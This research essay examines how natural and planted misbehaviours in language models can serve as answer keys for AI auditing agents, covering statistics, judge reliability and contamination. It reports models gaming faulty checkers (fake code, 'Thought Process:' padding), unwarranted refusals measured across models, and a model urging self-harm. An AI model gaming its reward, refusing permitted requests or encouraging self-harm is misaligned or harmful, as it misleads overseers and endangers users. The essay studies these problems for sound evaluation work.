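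Each version of the prompt received 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. With 121 versions, a few are likely to stand out by chance. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation. But the judge model misgraded about 9% of the 85 answers that a person also graded, an error rate about as large as the effect. An auditing agent would need roughly 400 answers with the trigger and 400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

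A related finding is much easier to test. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning, while Western models almost always wrote the code. CrowdStrike's published comparison doesn't name the two Western models, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly.

The last candidate involves an agent's task rather than a chat. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. One of the company's files revealed that its main client was using the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of these runs, but never when the file was mundane. DeepSeek v3.2 never added one in either case. The researchers built the scenario but didn't train Kimi to respond this way.

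| Behavior | Model | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses distress when users keep rejecting its answers | Gemma 3 27B | Over 70% of eight-turn runs, under 1% in other families (Soligo and colleagues) | No second team has repeated the measurements |
| Refuses political topics | DeepSeek-R1 70B | Refuses topics that Llama 3.3 70B discusses (Rager and colleagues) | Only six requests per topic |
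| Refuses to write code for Falun Gong, and writes less secure code on some political prompts | DeepSeek-R1 | 45% refusals; 27.2% vulnerable code against 19% (CrowdStrike) | Unnamed comparison models; the difference in code security is small |
| Warns investors about a client's human rights abuses | Kimi K2.5 | 65% of runs, never in DeepSeek v3.2 (Aditya and Gerson) | One invented scenario |

There are ten usable cases if a team's own repeat tests count as replication: these four, Qwen3's false answers, OLMo 2's safety failure, and the four Tülu 3 habits that researchers tested by retraining the model or changing its prompts. If a second team has to find the behavior independently, only the censorship clearly qualifies.

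### Candidates that don't qualify yet

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for differences between models from different families. A crosscoder is related to a sparse autoencoder but learns one set of features for the activations of two models. Their version reserves some features for each model alone. When they compared Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in every training run, which adds evidence for an already well-established case.

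The other features are less convincing as cases. One in Llama represented American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made the model declare America superior. But Llama gave a balanced answer without this intervention, so an auditor would have nothing to find. Another feature controlled refusals over copyright in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which Jiralerspong and Bricken hadn't expected. It could become a usable case if someone measured how often the model refuses ordinary requests over copyright. Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior.

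Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behavior. According to a summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab worked on Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages. In one case, Qwen told a depressed user to carve a letter into their skin. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, points out that these methods don't show how likely such situations are in real use. A single harmful reply is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't establish a tendency.

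"Glitch" tokens, which Shallow Review's *Model psychopathology* lists as a research topic, are unsuitable for another reason. They are vocabulary entries that a model rarely or never saw in training, and they can make it produce bizarre output. A simple program could find them by asking the model to repeat each entry in turn, so they wouldn't test an agent's ability to form and check a hypothesis.

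### Why there are so few

Reports of strange behavior are now plentiful. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogs more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six recent open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. The estimated rate of each pattern, based on resampled responses, ranges from about 1% to nearly 100%. In one entry, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat.

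The Russian replies would make a good case because anyone can recognize them without a judge model. But before the entry could serve as an answer key, someone would have to find out which other prompts produce Russian, whether the lifeboat or the formatting of the question matters, and whether the other five models do the same.

This work can be slow even for one behavior. Aditya and Gerson found that Kimi's warnings to investors fell from 65% to 35% of runs when they removed the ethical content from the file, and to about 3% only when they also removed several other reasons for a warning. Replacing Myanmar with Sweden had an effect only after the stronger reasons were gone. The recipient also mattered, with Kimi adding a warning to 88% of emails to the company's board and 11% of emails to landlords. An answer key containing only "Kimi reports wrongdoing" would therefore be wrong for most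 emails to landlords, and the researchers could learn this only by testing many versions of the task.

Scoring also needs care. An early judge for WeirdChat counted advice to put ice on one's skin as encouraging self-harm, and people had to review transcripts over several rounds before the rubrics worked. The final judge, Gemma 4 31B, is also one of the six models in the catalog, so it might overlook faults it shares with the models it scores. *Toward a public science of model behavior*, an essay from Transluce, says building and validating such tests often takes substantial effort, partly because researchers have no shared infrastructure for it.

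Researchers also prefer to document striking behaviors, so mild ones, such as being slightly too willing to recommend one brand of software, rarely get papers. Chowdhury and colleagues ranked their entries by how surprising or dangerous they were. Jiralerspong and Bricken first filtered their features for potentially concerning ones, and they had expected the political features because of earlier work.

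This could make agents score higher on natural cases than they would in real audits. Suppose an agent finds 90% of conspicuous behaviors and 30% of subtle ones, and real models have equal numbers of both. The agent would find 60% of behaviors overall. But if nine in ten documented cases are conspicuous, it would score 84% on them. Adding more cases in the same proportions would make the 84% estimate more precise but no closer to 60%.

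Finally, many cases share a cause. Google's Gemini models show a milder form of Gemma's distress, and many Chinese models censor the same subjects. Murray and colleagues ran their search tool on seven models from five developers and found unwarranted refusals in at least 97% of the results for five of the models. When a fault is this common, it's hard to find a comparison model without it, and cases in different models may mostly repeat each other.

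Related models still need separately documented answer keys, because evidence about one may not hold for another. Casademunt and colleagues left the 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 out of their censorship test because it told far fewer falsehoods than the full R1. But CrowdStrike found that the same 70B model was often more biased than the full R1 on the coding tasks.

### How much can ten cases show?

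Suppose that an agent finds the behavior in seven of ten natural cases. Its true success rate, meaning the rate it would have over a very large number of similar cases, could be quite different from 70%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

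If an agent finds the behavior in 7 of 10 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is (0.892 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 40% to 89%. The agent could be finding the behavior in less than half of such cases or in almost 90% of them. AuditBench has 56 models. If the agent found the behavior in 39 of 56, the observed rate would be almost the same, but the interval would narrow to about 57% to 80%.

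This calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and AuditBench's aren't. Its 56 models are 14 behaviors, each trained into four models. If an agent recognizes flattery in one of the four, it is more likely to recognize it in the others. When n cases come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results in the same group, the cases are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. At r = 0 each model counts fully, and at r = 1 each group counts as a single case. With r = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the 56 models are worth 56 / 2.5, or about 22. The interval for a 70% success rate then widens to about 49% to 85%.

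Correlation reduces the effective number of natural cases by an even larger share. Of the ten above, four come from Tülu 3 and three involve Chinese censorship. If the same correlation holds within each of these two groups and there is none elsewhere, the ten cases provide about as much information as five independent ones. Seven successes in ten would then be compatible with any true success rate from about 31% to 92%.

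Repeating audits doesn't make up for having few cases. Running 16 audits on each of ten unrelated cases gives 160 results, but if results on the same case have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 19 independent results, and no number of extra runs would raise that above 20. More runs improve the estimate of how an agent does on these ten behaviors, but finding out how it does on others requires new cases.

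Ten cases can still reveal a large failure. If an agent succeeds on 90% of planted cases but only two of ten independent natural ones, the 95% confidence interval for the natural cases is about 6% to 51%, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Ranking two good agents is much harder. If both try the same ten cases, only the cases where exactly one succeeds help rank them. One agent would have to win six of these and lose none to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance, because five wins and no losses would give a p-value of about 6%.

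### Where could more cases come from?

Automated search is already the largest source of candidates, and the next step is to turn some of them into cases. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user queries that make a model break its guidelines. A category is closer to an answer key than a single prompt is, because it partly describes when the behavior occurs. Bloom, an open-source tool from Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), generates scenarios for a behavior that a researcher specifies and measures how often and how severely the behavior occurs. Running it on several models would give a rate for each model and a comparison between them.

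A search keeps the behaviors that scored highest, and some high scores are due to luck or mistakes by the judge, so the reported rates tend to be too high. Researchers can correct for this by measuring again with new prompts and a different judge, and dropping the behaviors that don't replicate.

Real conversations give more realistic rates, but researchers need far more samples. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its own models write new final replies. Anyone could do the same with an open-weight model. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once, the number of samples researchers need is about 3 divided by the behavior's rate. That is 300 samples for a behavior that occurs in 1% of replies, and 100,000 for one that occurs in 0.003%. They would also need more than one example of the behavior to write an answer key.

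Comparing successive checkpoints can make rare behaviors easier to see. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* takes the scores from a model before and after some training and exaggerates the change:

amplified score = score after + α(score after − score before)

A larger α makes the exaggeration stronger. Goodfire tried this on OLMo 2 1B with one harmful request. The model refused it in all 50,000 attempts before reinforcement learning and complied in about 1 in 100 attempts afterwards. After 5% of this training, the model still never complied in 50,000 attempts with ordinary sampling, but it complied in 1 in 25 with amplified sampling. That is about four times the finished model's rate, so amplification can show which behaviors to look for but not how common they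 are. Before a behavior becomes a case, someone has to observe it in the released model without amplification.

An agent can also compare two versions of a model through chat alone. The agent in Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* sends the same prompts to both versions and reports differences that hold up on repeated testing. It seldom reported a difference when the two models were identical. When it compared two versions of Gemini, it found that one repeatedly named the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne". Gemini isn't downloadable, so this isn't a usable case, but the same agent could compare generations of Qwen or Gemma. It was better at finding what had changed than at finding the conditions under which the change appears, so people would still have to work out those conditions for an answer key. A difference between versions may also be a deliberate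 improvement.

Developers' own incident reports are useful because they describe behavior that happened in real work. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects such reports, including 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 that companies shared anonymously. But the public accounts often contain little detail, and Anthropic's Claude models aren't available to download. Researchers could recreate the situations with open-weight models and see whether any of them behave the same way. Any that did would be new cases, and researchers would need to measure how often each model shows the behavior.

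## How certain can the answer key be?

More cases help only if their answer keys are right. A full key makes four claims about a model, and each one needs its own kind of evidence. For the false denials in Tülu 3, the claims would be:

- The behavior exists. Tülu 3 denies true facts about who invented what.
- It occurs within stated bounds. It happens when someone asks when a person invented something.
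- It has a stated cause. The model learned the habit partly from correct denials in its training data.
- The model has no other behavior worth reporting.

Few answer keys include the last claim explicitly, but anyone who marks a report wrong because it isn't in the key assumes that claim is true.

### What planting a behavior settles

Planting a behavior helps most with establishing its cause. Researchers have the same model without the extra training, so if only the trained version shows the behavior, the training caused it. The other claims in the answer key still need tests.

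Training can fail to produce the intended behavior, so Sheshadri and colleagues tested each AuditBench model in 50 scenarios written to bring out its intended behavior. All 56 models showed that behavior more strongly than the unmodified Llama did.

The bounds are less certain, because researchers know which trigger they intended but not which one the model learned. A model trained to favor a diagnosis for women might favor it for everyone. Wang and colleagues checked for this by measuring how often their medical models chose the biased answer in cases with the trigger and in matching cases without it.

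An answer key can also describe a behavior as more stable than it is. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned models often contradict themselves when asked the same question again, while leading commercial models rarely do. If a model with a planted behavior names a different favorite country each time it is asked, a key that lists a fixed preference is wrong.

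Planting a behavior is weakest as evidence that the model has no others worth reporting. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviors they hadn't planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the target model finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these targets were models trained with KTO. The team found that, on average, 11.2% of the KTO training examples had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. On prompts chosen to test for the fault, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. Before the correction, an agent that correctly reported this behavior would have been wrong according to the answer key.

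The corrected models still had side effects. They sometimes invented facts, such as a parameter count for PRISM-4, or went off topic. Some models with planted behaviors also leak their training data. Few teams look for such effects. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier papers. All 11 reported how often the planted behavior appeared, but only four fully reported the model's general knowledge, and none fully reported its chat quality.

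### How strong is the evidence for a natural case?

For a natural case, the evidence can be anything from a single transcript to a retraining experiment.

| Level of evidence | What someone has done | What it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | Recorded one or a few transcripts | The model produced this output at least once | Qwen telling a user to carve a letter into their skin |
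| Measured rate | Sampled many replies and compared them with another model's | The behavior exists, at about this rate on these prompts | Distress in Gemma 3 |
| Replication | Found the behavior again as a second team, with different prompts | It doesn't depend on one team's prompts or judge | Censorship in Chinese models |
| Causal test | Changed the training data, retrained, and measured the change | The data contributed to the behavior | False denials in Tülu 3 |

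Anecdotes are weak evidence of a behavior because models answer with some randomness. The scan of AuditBench transcripts flagged several other strange behaviors, but when the team repeated the prompts and collected about 17,000 new responses in all, each behavior appeared less than 1% of the time. The flagged examples may have occurred by chance.

A causal test ranks highest because it supports the claim about cause and strengthens the claim that the behavior exists. If the behavior's rate rises and falls with changes in the training data, a mistake by the judge is an unlikely explanation. But a causal test doesn't replace replication, since the same team may have used the same prompts throughout. No level of evidence can show that a model has no other behavior worth reporting, because a search can only show that other behaviors are rare on the prompts it tried.

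Rates measured on researchers' prompts may also differ from rates in ordinary use, which developers can check against their production data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compares the rates of 19 kinds of unwanted behavior in OpenAI models' WildChat replies with estimates from roughly 200,000 or more production conversations per model. For 95% of the predictions, the WildChat rate was within a factor of 11 of the production rate. A habit specific to GPT-5.1 Thinking, using its web search tool as a calculator, also appeared in the WildChat replies at about the production rate.

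For six categories related to agentic work, such as misreporting whether a task is finished, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats from 2023 and 2024, so it contains little agentic work.

Public chats can therefore show whether a behavior occurs in roughly one reply in 100 or one in 10,000, but can't reliably distinguish 1% from 3%, so a key that relies on them should give an order of magnitude. Nobody has complete production data for an open-weight model, because anyone can run it privately, but a company that hosts the model could check the rate on its own traffic. The accuracy of estimates from public chats may also differ from OpenAI's, because Sheahan and Carroll measured models with their safety systems in place, and people who download a model may not use such systems.

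### When the key is incomplete

Suppose an agent reports ten behaviors. One is in the answer key, three are real but undocumented, and six are false. The agent's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 10% when measured against the key, but its true precision is 40%.

This is a familiar problem in machine learning, called learning from positive and unlabeled data. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. If a record doesn't mention diabetes, the patient may not have it, or nobody may have tested for it. Likewise, a behavior missing from the key may be absent from the model, or present but undocumented. The simplest and most naive assumption, according to Bekker and Davis, is that everything unlabeled is negative.

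They define the label frequency, c, as the share of true cases that have a label. In the example, the key lists one of the four real behaviors the agent found, so c is 0.25 and

measured precision = c × true precision = 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10

If documentation were random, c would be about the same for every agent, so measured precision would be too low for all of them but would still tend to rank them correctly. In practice, people mostly document striking behaviors. If a key lists half of the striking behaviors and a tenth of the subtle ones, an agent with four real, striking findings among ten reports has an expected measured precision of 20%. An agent with six real, subtle findings among ten reports has an expected measured precision of 6%, even though more of its reports are true.

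Tests of bug-finding agents show how large the gap can be. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had ten models search 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025. The key contained 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Measured against this key, no agent had a precision above 8.1%. But a panel of four of the ten models tried to reproduce samples of the findings and confirmed 84% of those that weren't in the key. Paina and colleagues also estimated how many of the bugs in the early-2025 versions maintainers would fix within five to ten years. An agent that found exactly those bugs would have a measured precision of only 26–47%.

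But a real finding may not be worth reporting. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs that agents reported would still be unfixed after ten years. An auditing agent could likewise report hundreds of real but trivial behaviors, such as frequent use of bullet lists.

An incomplete answer key becomes more misleading as the systems it tests get better. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examined searches that researchers would normally count as failures because none of the top documents was on a list of known relevant ones. According to one AI grader, 84% of these searches had actually failed when the search system was weak, but only 21% had when it was strong, because the strong system often found good documents that nobody had labeled.

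One response is to leave precision unmeasured. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) reports only the share of known flaws that each agent finds. Reporting a real flaw missing from the answer key therefore never lowers an agent's score, but neither does a false alarm.

### What errors in scoring do to training

When an agent trains on a case, scoring errors become part of its reward. Let p be the agent's true success rate, a the probability that the judge accepts a false report, and b the probability that it rejects a true one. If an accepted report earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, then

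expected reward = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.4, an agent that is right 30% of the time scores 0.215 on average, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 0.325. The real gap of 0.20 shrinks to 0.11, so telling the two agents apart would take nearly three times as many attempts as with perfect scoring.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how training depends on the factor 1 − a − b. The model learns more slowly if the factor is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. Their experiments on programming tasks fit this prediction. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an 8B model trained with 20% noise in its rewards scored within one percentage point of a model trained on clean rewards. But the prediction does not always hold. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies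 of faulty reward signals, reports that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, even though the factor was still positive, at 0.4.

The calculation of slower learning applies to random errors, but an incomplete key produces systematic ones. The judge rejects the same undocumented behavior every time an agent reports it, and an agent can learn from that pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a checker designed to make specific mistakes. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the model stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model began to write fake code with made-up results. Its accuracy ended below 1%, compared with about 86% under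 a perfect checker. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict this collapse.

An auditing agent that avoids reports the judge rejects would stop looking for undocumented behaviors, whereas a model that avoids a particular format doesn't get worse at arithmetic. If the answer key contained mostly striking behaviors, training would probably teach the agent to ignore subtle ones, and its score would rise as it did so. The arithmetic experiments make this likely, but they didn't involve audits.

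### How reliable are judge models?

Matching a report with a written key is fairly easy for a judge model. The judge that Paina and colleagues used found 97.6% of 67 matches that experts had confirmed, and 98.8% of the matches it made were correct. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings and wrongly rejected the other two. The team also checked every finding the judge had accepted in the full evaluation and found one error.

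With judges this accurate, most rejections of true reports would come from gaps in the key. But judges may be less accurate in behavioral audits than these results suggest, because a bug has a definite place in the code, while it can be hard to say whether "tells users what they want to hear" is the same behavior as "defers to users even when they're wrong".

Judges are much less reliable when they have no answer key. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. Running a judge twice is therefore a poor test of whether it is right. Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models were worth only about two independent votes. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents unanimously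 endorsed a claim that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to attack the claim. A single test of the software proved that the flaw didn't exist.

Training can also make a reliable judge unreliable, because the agent may discover what the judge wrongly accepts. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a judge tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning. After training against this judge, the model produced just "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

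A judge may also favor models related to it. Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI judge to compare 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI. Switching to another OpenAI judge reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models. The ranking therefore depended little on which of the two judges was used, but both could still favor OpenAI's models. A judge from a different company would be a better check for this bias.

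### Working with an uncertain key

The most useful remedy is to test reports that don't match the key instead of marking them wrong. The agent has to state what the target does and under what condition. Researchers, or a program, can then write new prompts that do and don't meet that condition, collect replies from the target and a comparison model, and check whether the predicted difference appears.

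*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) automates much of this. One language model typically reads 20 pairs of replies from two models and proposes a difference between the two models. Another scores replies to new prompts without being told which model wrote each one, and a statistical correction is meant to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the differences that pass. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses a similar blind judge and randomizes the order of the two replies, so that any bias toward the first reply doesn't consistently favor one model.

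Testing is easier if the agent has to supply evidence. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), a finding meets the standard only if it is real, isn't a repeat, claims no more than its evidence shows, and comes with stored output from running a program. This standard is demanding, since 17 of 50 randomly chosen findings came without a runnable program. The equivalent for an auditing agent is prompts and replies that show the behavior, along with similar prompts that don't trigger it. Sheshadri and colleagues already ask their agent for both.

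A new experiment can't show what the agent missed, so measuring that still requires documented behaviors. It also can't establish whether a behavior matters. Human review is most useful for that judgment, but even careful graders can disagree. Two AI scorers in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* gave the same grade to 47 of 50 random findings. But in one category of 17 findings, one scorer graded 14 as nitpicks and the other graded 14 as real problems. Reviewers therefore need a written rule for what is worth reporting.

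People can't review every attempt during training, but they can review a sample of rejected reports to estimate b. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of rejected answers to a second checker and uses the results to correct the training. This raised a test score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the main checker was rejecting correct answers because of their format. But a correction of this kind failed when the wrong answers in the key resembled the model's own mistakes, so knowing the average error rate isn't always enough to correct systematic errors.

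Graded credit reduces the harm from a single scoring mistake. A report could earn part of the reward if it names the right behavior but the wrong trigger, or if it describes an unlisted behavior that reproduces. Some evidence for this comes from math training without an answer key, where Gupta and Joshi describe a checker whose approvals were right only 25–39% of the time. Using the checker to give some answers more weight in a vote beat ordinary voting in all 15 comparisons, but using it to discard answers did harm.

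When a test doesn't settle whether a report is true, the judge can decline to score it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) allows four verdicts: pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated. Inconclusive results may be common. When Paina and colleagues graded 180 findings by hand, either they or the AI panel found 49 inconclusive. In training, an agent could exploit this by learning to make claims that nobody can test. A small penalty for each report, or a limit on the number of reports, would discourage this.

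Confirmed findings should then go into a new, numbered version of the key. Since an open-weight model doesn't change, researchers can rescore old reports against the new version. Removing entries needs more care. Paina and colleagues had an AI agent review all 2,457 bugs in their key, and it rejected 8.5% of them. They then checked 100 bugs by hand and rejected 12, only six of which the agent had rejected. They left the key unchanged because the two reviews agreed little more than chance would predict. Failing to reproduce a behavior on the same model, with the original prompts and enough samples, would be a better reason to remove it than one reviewer's opinion.

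## Can an agent recall the answer instead of finding it?

Even a correct answer key doesn't test an agent's ability to investigate if the agent already knows the answer. An agent can get the answer without investigating in four ways:

- Its training data describe the behavior. An agent that has read about Qwen3 may remember that the model censors Chinese politics.
- It searches the web during the task and finds the paper that documents the behavior.
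- It recognizes the target's family from its style or configuration, then guesses that the target behaves like its relatives.
- The target has itself trained on reports about its family, and repeats them when the agent asks about its faults.

A model's family can be fairly easy to recognize. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of AI-driven hacking, reviews earlier work in which a classifier used text alone to tell five companies' models apart with 97% accuracy. Another system identified an agent's model family from its shell commands in 98% of sessions, though it only had to choose among seven models in one scenario. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a method that assigned 165 models to families from one-token answers with 59.5% accuracy, compared with 18.4% by chance. An auditing agent has no special training for this, but it can often ask the target who made it.

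A target model trained on reports about its model family can mislead an audit in two ways. It may repeat a report that is true of an older model but not of itself, and it may also start to behave as the reports describe. Training on descriptions alone was enough to give some AuditBench models their behaviors, and Sheshadri and colleagues found these models easier to audit than the ones trained on demonstrations. But each of these models was trained on 40,000 documents about one behavior, so a few papers scattered through ordinary training data probably have a much weaker effect.

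One result from the censorship experiments may be an example of such recall. When Casademunt and colleagues had Qwen3 continue an article about a censored Chinese AI, it often included false claims but presented them as what a censored model would say. Qwen3 may have learned what such a model would say from reports about Chinese models, or it may just have followed the article's wording.

### Why natural cases are exposed from the start

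A natural case becomes usable when someone documents it, preferably with prompts that others can reuse and a replication by a second team. Each step usually puts the answer online. Casademunt and colleagues deliberately chose well-known topics and published their questions, code and transcripts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, notes that contamination is worst for benchmarks whose answers come from published papers, because those papers are very likely to be in the training data.

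An agent may also be able to recall planted behaviors once they are published. Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench's models, training data and list of behaviors. An agent that recalls the list can narrow PRISM-4's behavior to 14 options. Each run allows ten guesses, so the agent could name ten of the 14 at random and succeed about 71% of the time without querying the target. The best tool in the published tests reached 58.0%. Those tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, which predates the AuditBench paper, but later agents may have been trained on the paper.

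To guard against recall, a team can train a new behavior into a model and keep that behavior secret. It can't ensure that an unplanted behavior stays secret, because the model is already public and anyone may discover the behavior and publish it.

### What contamination has done to other benchmarks

The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from 12 public Python projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

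One was faulty scoring. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The other was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given little more than the problem's ID number.

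These two faults made each other worse. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. An audit could go wrong in the same way if its answer key requires a detail that nobody could find by questioning the target, because only an agent that has read the paper could then get full marks.

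OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of contamination. But a later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so less contamination doesn't mean more reliable scoring.

Reciting a fix shows that a model has seen it, but not how much this raises its score. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the projects. They reworded each problem, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. All four models they tested then solved fewer problems.

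| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 problems with the most evidence of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Most of the drop in success came from renaming, which on its own lowered success by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points in the three models tested this way. Rewording the problem lowered it by at most 2.0 points.

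The disguise might make the problems harder, so Chen and colleagues also tried it on 110 problems newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but not very strongly, because the effect would be hard to see in so few successes. With the disguise, the model lost about a quarter of its successes on the older problems, and a quarter of its 19 successes on the new ones would be only four or five problems.

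Searching during a test can also reveal answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents medical questions and checked which pages the agents opened. On the older MedMCQA benchmark, the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions could be found online. The agent was right 97.5% of the time when it found the answer, compared with 84.4% when it found only pages related to the benchmark. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another benchmark, MedQA.

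Overall, search-time contamination raised scores by at most 4%. It could matter more in an audit, because a medical benchmark has hundreds of questions with separate answers, while the abstract of a single paper may contain the whole answer to a natural case.

### Has anyone measured recall in audits?

No published study seems to have measured how often auditing agents recall a behavior instead of finding it. The closest evidence is about tools such as activation oracles, which use one language model, the verbalizer, to describe another model's activations.

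*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tests two such tools on questions like which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better tool was right 64% of the time, and so was the same Llama model when it saw only the original text and no activations. With Ministral 8B, the tool scored 61% and the text-only control scored 68%.

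The researchers then trained the target on made-up facts about made-up people. The verbalizer had not been trained on these facts, and both tools scored zero. When the researchers instead trained only the verbalizer on the facts, the better tool attributed them to the target in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the type of fact. Some of these answers probably matched the facts by chance, since each type had at most ten possible answers. But a tool that faithfully described the target should not have reported the facts at all.

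An auditing agent could make the same mistake by reporting what it has read about Qwen models when the Qwen model it is auditing behaves differently. Four tests can help researchers detect this.

### Scoring the agent on the name alone

The simplest test is to give the agent the model's name, but no access to the model or the web, and ask it to predict the behavior. The researchers then subtract this score from the agent's score with access. Suppose the agent scores 0.80 with access and 0.65 from the name alone. Access added

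0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15

so only 0.15 of the score is clear evidence of investigation. Both conditions need the same judge and the same number of guesses. Running the test again with web access but no target shows how much the agent could gain by searching.

The difference doesn't measure the agent's skill directly, because the agent might also have found some of the behaviors it remembered. A fairer estimate looks only at the behaviors it couldn't name in advance. If A is the score with access and N is the name-only score, the share of these that it found is

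(A − N) / (1 − N) = 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43

This assumes that the agent never loses a correct answer by investigating, which may be false. In an experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), search agents answered difficult questions first without tools and then with a search engine from which researchers had removed all the useful documents. The share of questions they answered correctly in at least one of four attempts fell from 26.1% to 6.2% on average. The useless results had apparently made them abandon answers they already had. An auditing agent could likewise abandon a correct answer it remembered after a few uninformative conversations.

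A high name-only score also doesn't prove that the agent remembers anything, because an agent could guess that a Chinese model censors politics without having read about that model. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) show why a control is needed. They asked GPT-4.1 which files a software fix would change, without letting it see the code. It got 71% right on problems from SWE-bench Verified, which on its own would suggest memorization, but it also got 61% right on similar problems from the same projects that weren't in the benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 points, so GPT-4.1 may have had no advantage on the benchmark problems.

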